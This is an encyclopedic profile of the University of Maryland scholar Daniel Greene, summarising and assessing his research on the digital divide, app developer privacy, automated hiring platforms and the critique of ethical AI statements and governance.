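# Daniel Greene, scholar of technology, work and inequality at the University of Maryland

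## Career path and early research

Daniel Greene studies how technology changes work and who benefits. He is an associate professor in the College of Information at the University of Maryland, College Park. The university's profile, *Daniel Greene*, describes him as an interpretive social scientist whose research is ethnographic, historical and theoretical. Ethnographers observe and talk with people at length in the places where they live or work. Much of his theoretical writing belongs to political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and state power shape one another. He is also vice president of the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors. Several scholars share his name, and his dissertation and some of his papers appear under *Daniel Marcus Greene*.

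Greene was a social worker before spending six years as a graduate student in American Studies at Maryland. According to a biography from those years on Platform.coop, he did fieldwork in Washington's tech start-ups, public libraries and charter schools, and had side projects on the geography of digital labour and the ethics of drone-warfare memes. The fieldwork concerned the digital divide, the gap between people who have internet access, devices and computer skills and people who do not. He turned three years of this fieldwork into his doctoral dissertation, *The Promise of Access: Hope and Inequality in the Information Economy* (Greene, 2016), and later into a book with the same main title. Jason Farman directed the dissertation. Katie Shilton, an information scholar at Maryland, sat on the committee, and Greene thanks her for the time and space to finish.

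He had also been working with Shilton as a researcher in the university's Ethics and Values in Design Lab. Values in design is the study of how people build moral and political choices into technical systems, often without noticing.

In July 2016 Greene moved to Microsoft Research New England as a postdoctoral researcher in the Social Media Collective, a group of social scientists and humanities scholars inside the company's research arm. The group said in *Announcing our incoming Postdocs* that he would study the automation of human resources management, particularly technologies for hiring and firing. The group's alumni list includes two of his later co-authors. Ifeoma Ajunwa was an intern in 2015, and Luke Stark, with whom Greene would write about ethical AI, was an intern in 2014 and later a postdoc. The group, which dates from 2008, has since announced that it is closing.

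In *Written Testimony Submitted to the Maryland Senate Finance Committee*, Greene (2026) called his Microsoft post "terrific" and the money "great". He told the senators he left because he felt a pull home to serve the state, especially after former students wrote to him in distress about the murder of Richard Collins III on the College Park campus. He said the students felt that the university was not working for everyone, and that he had come to agree. Greene was arguing for faculty bargaining rights, and this account supports his argument, but it is consistent with the dates. Collins died in May 2017, about a year after Greene started at Microsoft.

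The same testimony states that he has been on the Maryland faculty for eight years. A year earlier, in the nearly identical *Written Testimony Submitted to the Maryland Senate Finance Committee*, Greene (2025) had said five. In *The iSchool Welcomes New Faculty This Fall* (29 August 2018), the University of Maryland announced him as an assistant professor coming from Microsoft, so the later figure is right to within a few months. He received tenure in 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Promotion and Tenure Awards*, and was signing as an associate professor by February 2025.

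### Capital in digital space

While still a graduate student, Greene wrote a long theoretical article, *The Digital Spatial Fix*, with Daniel Joseph, then at York and Ryerson universities in Toronto. Greene and Joseph (2015) asked what part digital technology plays when capitalism runs into a crisis. They started from a problem that Marx described and the geographer David Harvey developed. Capital has to keep moving to earn a profit, but its owners can produce nothing until they invest it in something fixed in place, such as a factory, a railway or a data network. Returns from that place eventually fall as competitors elsewhere adopt better methods, workers organise and demand weakens. Owners are then left with surplus capital they can't invest profitably, which Marxists call over-accumulation. The surplus loses its value unless somebody finds an outlet for it.

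Harvey calls this outlet a spatial fix. Investors can move production to another region, open markets abroad, or draw new people into wage labour, which has often meant taking away the land or other resources that let them live without wages. Marx called this last process primitive accumulation. Harvey also means "fix" in the addict's sense, because the new investment gets stuck too and investors start searching again.

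Greene and Joseph add three digital strategies to Harvey's three: "the primitive accumulation of time" on social media, "the annihilation of time by space" in the infrastructure of high-frequency trading, and "affect rent" in virtual worlds and markets for digital goods. In the social media case, access to the site is free, but the company records what its users do, packages the patterns and sells them to advertisers and data brokers. Greene and Joseph liken this to the enclosure of common land, except that the company encloses slivers of people's time.

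Dallas Smythe had made part of this argument in 1977, when he wrote that broadcasters sell audiences to advertisers and use programmes as a "free lunch" to attract them. Greene and Joseph see the reach of the collection as new. A Like button works at breakfast, on the train and in the office, so a bored employee who switches from a spreadsheet to Facebook is giving Facebook time that their employer is paying for. Citing figures from the media scholar Christian Fuchs, they report that Facebook had 4,000 paid employees, 845 million users, some 64 billion hours of use and $1 billion in profit in 2011. That is about 76 hours of use and a little more than a dollar of profit per user for the year.

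Much of this argument depends on the labour theory of value, the doctrine that profit derives ultimately from human work. Greene and Joseph explicitly hold to it, against Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who had argued that value in the new economy is beyond measure. A reader who regards scrolling as leisure, or as a fair swap of attention for a service, can accept the whole description of Facebook's business and still deny that anybody is accumulating labour. Greene and Joseph acknowledge a related difficulty. On Marx's terms, only "socially necessary" labour time counts, and nobody can judge that until the end of the process, so social networks may be overvalued. The article is entirely theoretical, and they offer their three fixes as prototypes to think with. Its most durable point may be that digital space consists of servers, cables and people writing code, and that somebody owns it.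 Greene returned to this point in his later work on internet property.

### What app developers mean by privacy

Greene's work with Shilton is far more empirical. It began with the question of why Android and iOS apps differ so much in how they treat personal data, when most of the people who write them work for neither Google nor Apple. In a 2015 test that Shilton and Greene cite, 73% of Android apps and 47% of iOS apps reported the user's location, and 49% of Android apps and 25% of iOS apps shared personally identifying information.

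Shilton and Greene (2017), in *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, studied discussions of privacy on two developer forums. On iPhoneDevSDK, an iOS forum that Apple does not run, they found 155 threads from 2009 to 2015 with substantive discussion of privacy. XDA, the much larger Android equivalent, yielded 485 results, and they took every third one. Both authors read the whole set to develop themes, then divided the threads between them and reviewed each other's coding every week. They were looking for threads in which an ordinary task had prompted a discussion of privacy. Shilton calls such a task a "values lever".

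On the iOS forum, discussion of privacy was most often prompted by Apple's approval process, in which the company vets every app before it reaches the store. Apple first published its review guidelines in September 2010, and privacy threads spiked in 2011 as developers tried to work out what the rules meant. Before the guidelines came out, a small French firm had complained that Apple rejected its call-recording app while a similar one stayed on sale. A forum veteran replied unsympathetically that the firm should have known, and that other people might rob a bank and get away with it. Technical limits also prompted discussion of privacy. A newcomer who asked how to film users without their knowledge got some technical pointers, but far more advice that this was an invasion of privacy.

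Google did not screen apps in this way, and Android developers could alter the operating system itself if it restricted them. Their discussions of privacy started from the permissions an app requests, from users asking for features, and above all from developers advertising privacy as a selling point. A parent on XDA asked why a children's painting app needed GPS coordinates and account data, and the developer removed the permissions. When another member polled the forum on a tool for controlling what each app could read, 162 people said they would use it and four said they would not.

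Developers on both platforms also argued about analytics, the usage data showing who is running their app and how. These threads give less support to the idea that discussion leads to better design. One Android developer required a data connection so that he could count his users. When people objected, he made a concession on the cost to their data plans but kept counting. Shilton and Greene observe that practical arguments often persuaded developers when moral ones failed.

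"Platform privacies", a companion article in the journal *New Media & Society* (announced by the Ethics & Values in Design Lab, 2017), examines what each group meant by privacy. Greene summarised it on the Social Media Collective blog in *How do mobile devs make privacy work?* (2017). Apple regulates apps closely but, in developers' view, somewhat capriciously. The effect is an "invisible fence": developers keep discussing what Apple means by privacy so that their apps will be approved. In practice, privacy mostly meant telling users about data collection and getting their consent. Android developers saw privacy as a defence that they and skilled hobbyists build against threats that include Google. One wrote of Facebook's app, "I can just hack something better." Most phone owners can't, and Greene grants that this arms race may leave them out. An earlier conference paper by Shilton and Greene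 (2016) discusses research on a similar attitude among open-source programmers, who treat code more as public speech than as private property.

The two authors conclude that Apple and Google are in effect private regulators of thousands of people they do not employ, and the forum threads support this well. They also suggest that iOS apps leak less data because Apple vets them, but they have less evidence for this and state it as a belief. Forum posts record what developers told one another, which may not match what they shipped. XDA also had many more hobbyists and users than iPhoneDevSDK, so some of the apparent differences between the platforms may be due to who posted on each forum.

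### One job application

Greene had taken the subject of hiring software to Microsoft, and it led to an article with Ajunwa, a scholar of law and work. Media and communication researchers had done most of the existing work on platforms. In *Platforms at Work*, Ajunwa and Greene (2019) wanted sociologists of work to study the platforms that people encounter through an employer. Their case study was the spread in the 1990s and early 2000s of automated hiring platforms, software that collects, sorts and screens job applications for employers. They gathered 135 texts from the trade press, the popular press and corporate archives, and tried to separate the promises made about the technology from what employers did with it.

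In *UMD iSchool's Dan Greene Explores Benefits and Challenges of Automated Hiring Platforms* (2019), the University of Maryland reprinted a passage that describes a job application to the department store Target. The applicant spends hours on the platform. She enters her work history, personal details and availability, agrees to background checks, and takes long tests of personality and skills. At nearly every point she picks from a preset menu. The work history page has a free text field that allows 32 characters for each past job, just enough for "Stocked shelves, worked register".

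Equifax, the data broker best known for consumer credit reports, designed the application system, and its software processes and ranks applicants according to Target's criteria. The pages carry Target's logo and colours, so an applicant might reasonably suppose that she is dealing with Target alone. She can only choose answers from the menus, and if she objects to a question, her only option is to give up the job. Ajunwa calls this arrangement "platform authoritarianism", in which the employer learns a great deal about the worker, who has no room to negotiate. A commentary from the ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, also applies the term to scheduling software that can leave employees with erratic shifts and no guaranteed hours.

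Ajunwa and Greene identify five things that such platforms let managers do, including capture information in standard fields that are easy to share across an organisation and transfer management techniques from one workplace to another. They argue that these capabilities together encourage managers to see workers as interchangeable "human capital", available on demand. Trade magazines and company archives are good evidence of what vendors were selling and what managers hoped to buy, but poorer evidence of what happened at the store, where a manager may have followed the ranking closely or barely looked at it.

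Ajunwa argues in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* that automated decisions have in some instances reproduced and amplified human bias, contrary to the usual defence of these systems that software has no prejudices. When this happens, the split between employer and vendor makes it hard to say who is responsible. American courts have begun to deal with that question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, the vendor of a hiring system through which he says he applied for more than a hundred jobs and got none. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, since on Mobley's account its software does more than apply their criteria by rote. In May 2025 she allowed his age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 and over.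 Neither order decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

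## The Promise of Access: why poverty is treated as a lack of technology

In 2013, posters advertising the city government's computer training began to appear in the Washington, DC, Metro, mostly in neighbourhoods that were still majority Black. Each showed the slogan "The internet: Your future depends on it" beside a photograph of a working-class Black resident who had taken the training and found an office job. One had been a beautician for 20 years. The slogan is also the title of the introduction to Greene's first book, *The Promise of Access: Technology, Inequality, and the Political Economy of Hope*, which MIT Press published in April 2021.

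Greene asks why the slogan sounds like common sense. He calls the belief behind it the access doctrine. Christine Wolf's review quotes his definition, which holds that new technologies and technical skills can solve poverty by giving people left out of the information economy a chance to catch up and compete. Greene thinks the doctrine has done little for the poor. He argues that it persists because it enables the schools and libraries that serve them to survive.

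### How the digital divide became a policy problem

The book's first chapter shares its title with an earlier article, *Discovering the Divide* (Greene, 2016), which applied frame analysis to the Clinton administration's papers, examining what they present as the problem and the solution, and what they leave out. In 1995 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, reported that a telephone line could lead a person to the riches of the Information Age, but that a computer and modem were fast becoming "the keys to the vault". Greene objects that the report never explains why people were shut out of those riches. It omits the automation and outsourcing of industrial work, stagnant wages since the 1970s, cuts to poor relief and the growth of prisons.

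Bill Clinton and Al Gore presented unequal internet access as a threat to the United States' position against Germany and Japan. They defined the problem as a shortage of human capital, the skills a person can sell on the labour market, and proposed to fix it by deregulating telecommunications and forming partnerships with business. "Access" came to mean the opportunity to compete in their documents.

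Earlier critics had complained that this way of talking turned a political problem into a technical one. Greene adds the connection to welfare and policing. The 1994 crime act paid for almost 100,000 new police officers. The 1996 welfare act replaced the main cash programme for poor families with one that limited the aid given to people who were not working, without providing training or creating jobs. Greene reads internet policy as the gentler side of the same project, in which the government equipped some poor people to compete and policed those who could not or would not. In his dissertation, he adds that the 1996 Telecommunications Act left Americans with slow, expensive internet and made schools and libraries the only places to get it free.

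The official papers are good evidence of how the administration described poverty, but they can't show how far the public accepted that description. Greene leaves the responses of the news media and citizens to later research.

### The start-up and the library

The University of Maryland says the book draws on five years of fieldwork in Washington's schools, libraries and start-ups. Greene's dissertation dates the fieldwork from spring 2012 to summer 2015, and two reviewers of the book also give 2012 to 2015, so the five years may include later work. By the end of the dissertation he had interviewed 60 people, many of them more than once, and had about 90 hours of recordings and 500 pages of typed notes. He changed the names of the company, the school and nearly all the people.

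Washington was growing richer, but very unevenly. Between 2007 and 2013 the median white wage rose by $3 an hour, the median Black wage by 90 cents and the median Latino wage by 30 cents. From 2002 to 2013 the city lost half its affordable housing. Meanwhile the mayor was courting technology companies with tax credits and hiring subsidies.

Greene spent the spring and summer of 2014 at a start-up he calls InCrowd. Its employees saw their work as a mission and had little patience for people who kept nine-to-five hours. Start-ups survive by "pivoting", or abruptly changing what they sell or whom they sell to. At the launch of SocialRadar, another local firm, Greene watched guests queue through downtown to try a social app. Within a year, the company had dropped its consumer business and was selling location technology to other companies. InCrowd's chief executive, Travis, wanted lower taxes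 on income and capital gains so he could reinvest the money in the firm. When Greene asked him about the mayor's defeat in the previous day's primary, Travis wasn't sure whether there had been an election and shouted down the hall to check.

A library can't pivot in this way because, as Rebecca Tushnet explains in her 2021 Jotwell review, a public institution can't exchange its clients for more promising ones. It can only keep reinventing its methods to persuade politicians and grant-makers to support it. Greene uses the term bootstrapping for how schools and libraries remodel themselves on technology start-ups, around the idea that the right tools and skills will overcome poverty.

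The main computer lab at the Martin Luther King Jr. Memorial Library downtown once had 14 Dells. By Greene's later visits, the library had 3-D printers, a much larger lab called the Digital Commons, and a glass-walled space called the Dream Lab where start-ups could work. One start-up, the mapping company Mapbox, got free space in exchange for occasionally teaching classes, and in June 2015 it raised $52.55 million. The library's regular users, most of them Black and homeless, sat on the other side of the glass. Many had nowhere else to go during the day because most shelters put residents out in the morning.

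The library's staff had to decide what patrons could do there. Computer sessions lasted seventy minutes. Patrons working on job applications could usually get more time, while those watching pornography might be interrupted by an on-screen message from a librarian. Sleeping was forbidden, but one librarian said staff would leave a dozing patron alone if he had a book or newspaper in front of him. When a group of mostly Black and Latino young men began playing loud Pokémon and Yu-Gi-Oh card games in a corner after school, a librarian invited a friend from the suburbs to run official leagues. These met in the Dream Lab one Saturday a month, when the start-ups were mostly away, and on some Thursday afternoons that partly overlapped with school hours. With the leagues in place, the staff could crack down on the daily games.

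### A study room becomes a test room

The school chapter shows most fully how bootstrapping changes a working day. The school, which Greene calls W.E.B. Du Bois, is a charter school, publicly funded but run outside the ordinary school system. It promised to get every student into "the college of their choice". Teachers trained in restorative justice avoided suspensions, and the school gave students laptops to use largely as they liked. Its first class of seniors, about sixty students, none of them white, had a large room called the Think Tank, with cubicles, bean bags and windows over the playing field. They studied there in free periods, charged their phones, painted and talked. After a grand jury declined to indict the police officer who killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the principal gathered them there in a circle to talk about it.

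In January 2015 the school's leaders found in the student database that only about a quarter of the seniors were on track to graduate. Teachers had been warning of this for months. The leaders ordered them to raise the number, and much of the effort went into data. Seniors began to receive "Work Hard" grades for their habits, and many chose phone use as the habit to improve. The school retroactively lowered the weight of first-quarter grades and set aside hours for students to redo assignments. Interviewees said some teachers added points whether or not the work had improved, though Greene did not see this happen.

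By March the pressure had reached Clara, who taught sociology and had helped students organise a walkout in support of Black Lives Matter. At a whiteboard showing pass rates, she told her class they could do better than 57% and walked them through their scores. With two weeks' notice to teachers, the school then took every laptop from the carts for most of the month to prepare for a standardised test. Tenth-graders sat the test in the Think Tank behind cardboard screens. The test disrupted Clara's course, which had examined how such tests reinforce racial inequality.

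For later classes, the staff planned to keep the laptops at school and close the Think Tank to seniors during their free periods. Irene, a strong student who had been at Du Bois since second grade, said her class had been "like little lab rats". The school's leaders answered to a city that judged charters by graduation rates and test scores. Each change was a reasonable way to improve those numbers, and nobody had set out to abandon the school's principles.

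### Why the belief survives

Greene does not think librarians and teachers are fools. Grant, a librarian in the Digital Commons, liked to count how many people were using the computers as the library intended. One afternoon he estimated four or five out of seventy-five, with the rest on games or social media. He also doubted that employers would welcome a homeless Black man with no college and little work history, even one who had mastered design software. He still thought that practising professional habits would help.

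The University of Maryland's 2022 article on the book sets out Greene's explanation. Librarians have faced decades of budget cuts while taking on the work of nurses, social workers and security guards. Computer training gives them a mission that politicians and donors understand, and that brings in money, buildings and jobs. Professionals also tend to generalise from their own lives. At Du Bois, a white calculus teacher asked whether the faculty's expectations were skewed because they had attended top colleges, and a Black college counsellor rebuked him or her for asking. Staff agreed to stop referring to their own college days, but they had few other models of success to offer. "Bridging organisations" such as Teach for America, which places graduates of elite colleges in poor schools, bring in examples from the private sector. Because nobody can say exactly when a library or school has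 succeeded, managers copy organisations that seem to have done so.

Disappointing results rarely weaken the belief, since managers can take them as a reason to try harder. Washington's library administrators conceded that the computer labs had not produced the entrepreneurs they wanted, and responded with a $208 million renovation. The building had needed renovating for decades, so the access doctrine may have influenced the plans more than the decision to fund them.

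Greene proposes a political alternative. He wants librarians and teachers to stop treating the people they serve as problems to solve, and to organise with them for the space and resources the whole community needs. His dissertation names policies that could follow: higher taxes on large incomes, capital gains and land, direct public employment, housing for homeless people, and social workers instead of police as the first point of contact. When the book came out, he invited libraries, anti-poverty groups and "iSchools", the information schools that grew out of library schools, to help build such alliances, in a notice in the University of Maryland College of Information Studies' *STEM Education Struggle in the U.S*. His own college is an iSchool, and a librarian in the dissertation remembers the "big stink" when it dropped the word "library" from its name in 2000. The proposal gives little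 detail about how an alliance would work, especially at a school like Du Bois, in a sector where most teachers have no union.

The book won the McGannon Book Award for the best book of 2021 on media policy, activism and social justice. Fordham University's McGannon Center awards the $2,000 prize on the advice of outside reviewers.

### How far the evidence goes

Roxanne Shirazi (2022), in *Book Reviews*, argues that Greene's account applies well beyond Washington, because many cities have also attracted start-ups with tax breaks, built neighbourhoods for their employees, and then asked public institutions to turn everyone else into entrepreneurs. The Clinton papers support her argument, since federal policy applied everywhere. But Washington is unusual because it largely escaped the 2008 recession, Congress has special powers over it, and charter schools taught about 44% of its students.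 Greene also chose InCrowd and Du Bois because they seemed to be among the best of their kind. That makes it harder to blame what he saw on incompetence, but it doesn't show how often other schools and libraries change in the same way. Even supporters of this kind of research have noticed the lack of evidence from other cities. Joe Straubhaar, who had led a study of internet access and gentrification in Austin, wondered aloud at a 2014 conference why nobody had repeated it elsewhere.

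Farhan Latif, a reviewer who has managed digital literacy programmes, raises another objection. He asks Greene to separate his critique of technology from his critique of capitalism, and suggests that access may still help people to change the system from within. Greene's own notes give this some support. When the library's log-in system broke down in December 2014, the building was open but empty. Irene used to carry an old Starbucks cup into the café near her home so that she could email her teachers without buying anything. Greene can reply that he never denied that computers are useful. Tushnet stresses that most of the poor people Greene interviewed had smartphones but lacked somewhere safe to be.

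Greene relies mainly on national labour statistics for his evidence on incomes. In his dissertation, he wrote that median pay for science and engineering graduates had been flat since 2000, and that the government expected much of the coming job growth in work such as home health care and food preparation. The 2022 article adds that analytical and critical thinking have raised wages more since 1979 than technical skills have. These figures are strong evidence against the hope that coding classes can lift whole communities, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular cleaner would earn more after a good course.

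Studies of individuals are more encouraging, with some qualifications. In *Wired and Hired* (2021), George Zuo found that employment and earnings rose among eligible low-income Americans where the cable company Comcast offered them cheap broadband. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad found that broadband in Norway helped skilled workers and hurt unskilled ones. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of training for particular industries and found substantial, lasting gains in earnings. Those programmes screened their applicants and gave them a good deal of support besides the training, which a public library open to everyone can hardly do. Greene's broader answer still holds, that schools and libraries do not control the labour market and that a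 course can help one person reach a good job without adding to the number of good jobs.

Federal support for digital inclusion has since proved less secure than the book might suggest. Congress provided $2.75 billion for it in the Digital Equity Act of 2021, but in May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the grants, which Trump called racist and illegal. Skills training kept its appeal, and in April 2025 Trump had signed an executive order promoting AI education in schools and AI apprenticeships. Wolf had remarked in her review that talk of inclusion was already moving on to AI and machine learning, while the faith in tools and skills stayed the same.

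## The critique of ethical AI with Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, 2019 to 2021

In late 2015, technology companies, academics and campaign groups began publishing principles for developing artificial intelligence responsibly. Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark wrote two critiques of these values statements and of the rules and standards that followed. Hoffmann, then at the University of Washington's Information School, has argued that the language of rights and antidiscrimination often fails to change the structures that produce injustice. Stark, another alumnus of the Social Media Collective, has likened facial recognition to plutonium. He was then working at Microsoft Research Montreal, and Microsoft belonged to one of the organisations the three examined and sponsored another, so he was partly writing about his own employer.

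### Seven statements

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark used frame analysis, as Greene had on the Clinton administration's papers, to find what a reader has to take for granted for a statement on ethical AI to make sense. The sociologist Gabriel Abend calls this the moral background, the assumptions about what ethics is and how it works behind particular moral claims. Two companies might disagree about selling software to the police, for example, but still agree that engineers should settle the question.

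Abend had found that the history of business ethics repeats itself. A scandal breaks, the public protests, executives lose their jobs, and ethicists preach that good morals are good business until the next crash. Greene and his co-authors saw the same cycle in the routine apologies of firms like Facebook.

Their sample ran from December 2015, when OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published its first statement, to May 2018. The Partnership on AI brought together Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Axon, the police supplier once called Taser, had created an AI ethics board of police officials and researchers after some criticism. Former industry insiders ran the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned against addictive design. Montreal academics led the Montreal Declaration, and computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists met each year at FATML, a workshop on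 fairness and accountability in machine learning. The last statement, the Toronto Declaration, came from human rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now.

Greene, as lead author, read the texts first and attached labels, or codes, to passages. For example, he coded passages that highlighted academic credentials as "expertise". He gradually extended this code to any decision or analysis that would need expert knowledge, even where the text only implied it, and added sub-codes such as "technical" and "legal". Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the shared themes and noted where the material diverged. Some divergences led the team to recheck the coding to make sure that similar passages had the same label. Others were findings, such as that legal as well as scientific knowledge counted as relevant expertise in the statements.

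They arrived at seven themes:

| Theme | What the statements assume |
|---|---|
| Universal concerns, objectively measured | AI affects everyone, people share an ethical language for discussing it, and researchers can measure its harms |
| Expert oversight | Technical experts, and secondarily legal ones, should identify the problems and solve them |
| Values-driven determinism | AI is coming whatever anyone does, yet the people who make it are responsible for its values |
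| Design as locus of ethical scrutiny | Ethics concerns how engineers design a system, and business decisions need less examination |
| Better building | The ethical response to a harmful system is to build a better one |
| Stakeholder-driven legitimacy | Wide consultation, mostly among experts, makes a decision ethical |
| Machine translation | A moral system is one whose workings people can inspect and understand |

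All seven statements rest on the premise that design is a proper subject for ethics. Greene and his co-authors regard this as a significant concession from an industry where many people held that technology is neutral. They recall that when Karl Popper lectured in Vienna in 1968 on "The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist", everyone in the room knew he meant nuclear and biological warfare. Computer engineers had no such shared understanding of their own work, and the statements were an attempt to create one.

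### Experts, design and better building

The evidence for expert oversight is strongest in the Partnership's material. Its website listed "Engagement of Experts" separately from "Engagement of Other Stakeholders", a group that ran from individual users to large corporations buying AI. Greene and colleagues write: "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." FATML's organisers and the drafters of the Toronto Declaration sought a wider range of people, but these were still experts of some kind. FATML's calls for papers were addressed to the "machine learning community" in 2014 and 2015, and by 2017 the organisers were also inviting practitioners from government and civil society. The Declaration's drafters wanted developers to learn human rights law or employ people who knew it.

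The statements gave business decisions much less scrutiny than design decisions. The Montreal drafters raised "the concentration of power and wealth" in a few AI companies, but their resulting principle was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the business of capturing attention, then proposed mainly design changes. Facebook was soon talking about "time well spent", and Google added "digital wellness" tools to Android. Greene and his co-authors suspect that this reluctance to discuss business also kept critics of the profit motive off the bodies that wrote the statements. They call this speculation because they had no access to decisions about whom to invite.

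If the business is not open to question, the remaining option is to build the technology better. When researchers found that facial recognition did badly on darker skin, for example, Microsoft responded by improving it. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests it would serve to identify Black people reliably, given how the police had used surveillance against them. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to deny the police new technologies, and made clear that his ethics board had no veto.

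Greene and his co-authors found no statement that offered not building a system as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest. Its drafters wrote that where the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to mitigate, companies "should consider not deploying a machine learning application". A company could follow this advice and keep building, since it only has to consider the alternative. Still, the finding is slightly too strong. The Partnership's members had promised to oppose technologies that would violate "international conventions or human rights", and a member that took the promise seriously would have to leave some systems unbuilt, though the promise does not specify any.

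*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* ends with a warning to scholars of values in design, who were used to being ignored but now found companies agreeing with them. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark write in the abstract that the statements "co-opt the language of some critics". The statements adopted the idea that poor ethics leads to bad design and bad design to harm, but often left out the goal of social justice. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark think other explanations of harm are equally plausible, including large corporations dominating politics without democratic accountability.

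The seven texts are a small and very varied sample. A call for papers at a machine learning workshop will address machine learning researchers, so its audience is weak evidence of who its organisers think should govern AI. Greene did the first round of coding alone, and the paper gives no measure of how often a second coder would have chosen the same labels. The long quotations let readers check many of the interpretations, and the contrast between experts and stakeholders is clear in them. The quotations don't show what any of the organisations did, since a company might publish a timid statement but cancel a dangerous project, or publish a bold one and go ahead.

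### From principles to governance

The second critique is much broader. *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems* (Stark, Greene and Hoffmann, 2020) examines nearly every method then available for governing artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML). The chapter appeared online in December 2020 and is part of Palgrave's 2021 collection *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*.

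Stark, Greene and Hoffmann begin with technical fixes. Computer scientists had turned fairness into statistical definitions, some for individuals and others for groups, without agreeing on what fairness meant. The three consider such tools necessary but able to address only a small fraction of the problem. They also found that statements of principle had changed little since 2019. Even the Vatican's February 2020 call for AI ethics, which IBM and Microsoft co-signed, had few visible links to Christian ethics.

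Technical standards turn principles into detailed procedures, but industry has a large role in writing them. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was developing a certificate for ethical AI, and only corporate members of its standards association could take part. One of its working groups was also drafting a rating system for contexts in which nobody should use automated facial analysis. This seems very close to an option not to deploy the technology, but the chapter gives it little attention.

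They saw more promise in algorithmic impact assessments, in which an institution examines the risks of an automated system before using it. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to consider how to regulate such systems. Its report two years later recommended creating a new city official, but critics complained that it proposed few other specific policies. Stark and his co-authors blame this on political pressure more than technical difficulty.

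Many campaigners had turned to human rights law instead, because people around the world recognise it and it covers companies as well as states. The chapter lists the drawbacks: enforcement against private firms is weak, the principles are abstract, and minimum standards do little about economic inequality. But Greene, Hoffmann and Stark also think that AI governance and human rights could both gain if people applied rights frameworks "carefully and radically". They are more critical of securitisation, the framing of AI as a matter of national security (such as an "arms race" between the United States and China), because it hands decisions to a few officials and specialists, much as the values statements did.

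The chapter concludes that each category of mechanism has in practice supported corporate and state power, yet Stark and his co-authors welcome local bans on facial recognition as a "first step". The two positions are compatible if the bans are too narrow to disturb that power, and they do note that most of the bans exempted private companies and schools and ignored related tools such as gait recognition. They also credit social justice groups with prompting many of the bans. On that account, a mechanism's value depends on who demands it and how far it reaches, so a verdict on whole categories is too blunt. They end with the milder claim that no existing mechanism is "entirely antithetical" to the economic system behind AI, but the same is true of most laws of any kind.

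Greene, Hoffmann and Stark offer two alternatives. The first is the Movement for Black Lives, which seeks a world without police and prisons. It called for an end to the mass surveillance of Black communities and for democratic oversight of the technology that public bodies buy and use. Its platform starts from the community its members want and works back to policies, whereas the values statements start from abstract principles. The second alternative is workplace democracy. The Tech Won't Build It campaign formed in 2018 around protests by Google employees against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and spread to firms including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Whatever their qualifications, these workers claimed a say because the companies couldn't make the products without them.

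Both alternatives are less separate from the mechanisms under criticism than the chapter suggests. A city council that votes down a surveillance contract is regulating. Technology workers can refuse to build a system, but they are fairly privileged, and their interests may not match those of the people under surveillance. They have kept trying, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 appeal in which nearly a thousand staff urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused because it objected to domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

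### A defence and a harsher critique

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, defend efforts to build better systems against what they call sociotechnical scepticism, a broad family of critiques that emphasize the harms of technology. They propose a pragmatism that judges each system by its consequences in a particular setting, compared with the available alternatives. The alternative to an algorithm is usually a bureaucracy, which has biases of its own. They cite a health screening algorithm, affecting millions of Americans, in which researchers found racial bias. Simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illness, a benefit that abandoning the algorithm might not bring.

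Watson and his co-authors add that opposing AI "on principle" makes no sense to a pragmatist, and that sweeping critiques can obstruct practical improvements. This is a stronger objection to the chapter than to the 2019 paper. In the paper, Greene and his co-authors complained that refusal was missing from the list of options, and anyone comparing a system with its alternatives needs to consider having no system. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Watson and his co-authors accept that self-regulation by AI developers has so far been ineffective and that people should oppose systems used for unethical purposes.

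Greene, Hoffmann and Stark consider ethics statements powerful because they set the terms of debate, but Luke Munn, a media scholar in New Zealand, thinks they barely affect how AI is made. In his paper "The uselessness of AI Ethics", the subject of an interview that Hendrix (2022) introduced in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Munn points to more than 80 sets of principles and finds most of them vague and unenforceable. Companies can stretch a word like "fairness" to fit what they already do, while the engineers carry on as before. Both views could be right, since a document that fails to restrain a company can still persuade the public that experts are dealing with the problem. Despite his title, Munn told his interviewer that principles are a good starting point if a profession agrees on what they mean in practice, and that he would like to see more ethics grounded in particular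 communities.

### Not building in 2026

The following comparison is this report's, not Greene's. Events in 2026 can show whether a description of seven texts from 2015 to 2018 still fits, though they can't refute it. Of the themes in that description, "better building" is now the most dated.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of people without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records three new provisions in Article 5, the list of prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through parliament, called it "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. He said that such apps overwhelmingly hurt women, whereas the Montreal Declaration refers universally to "all human beings".

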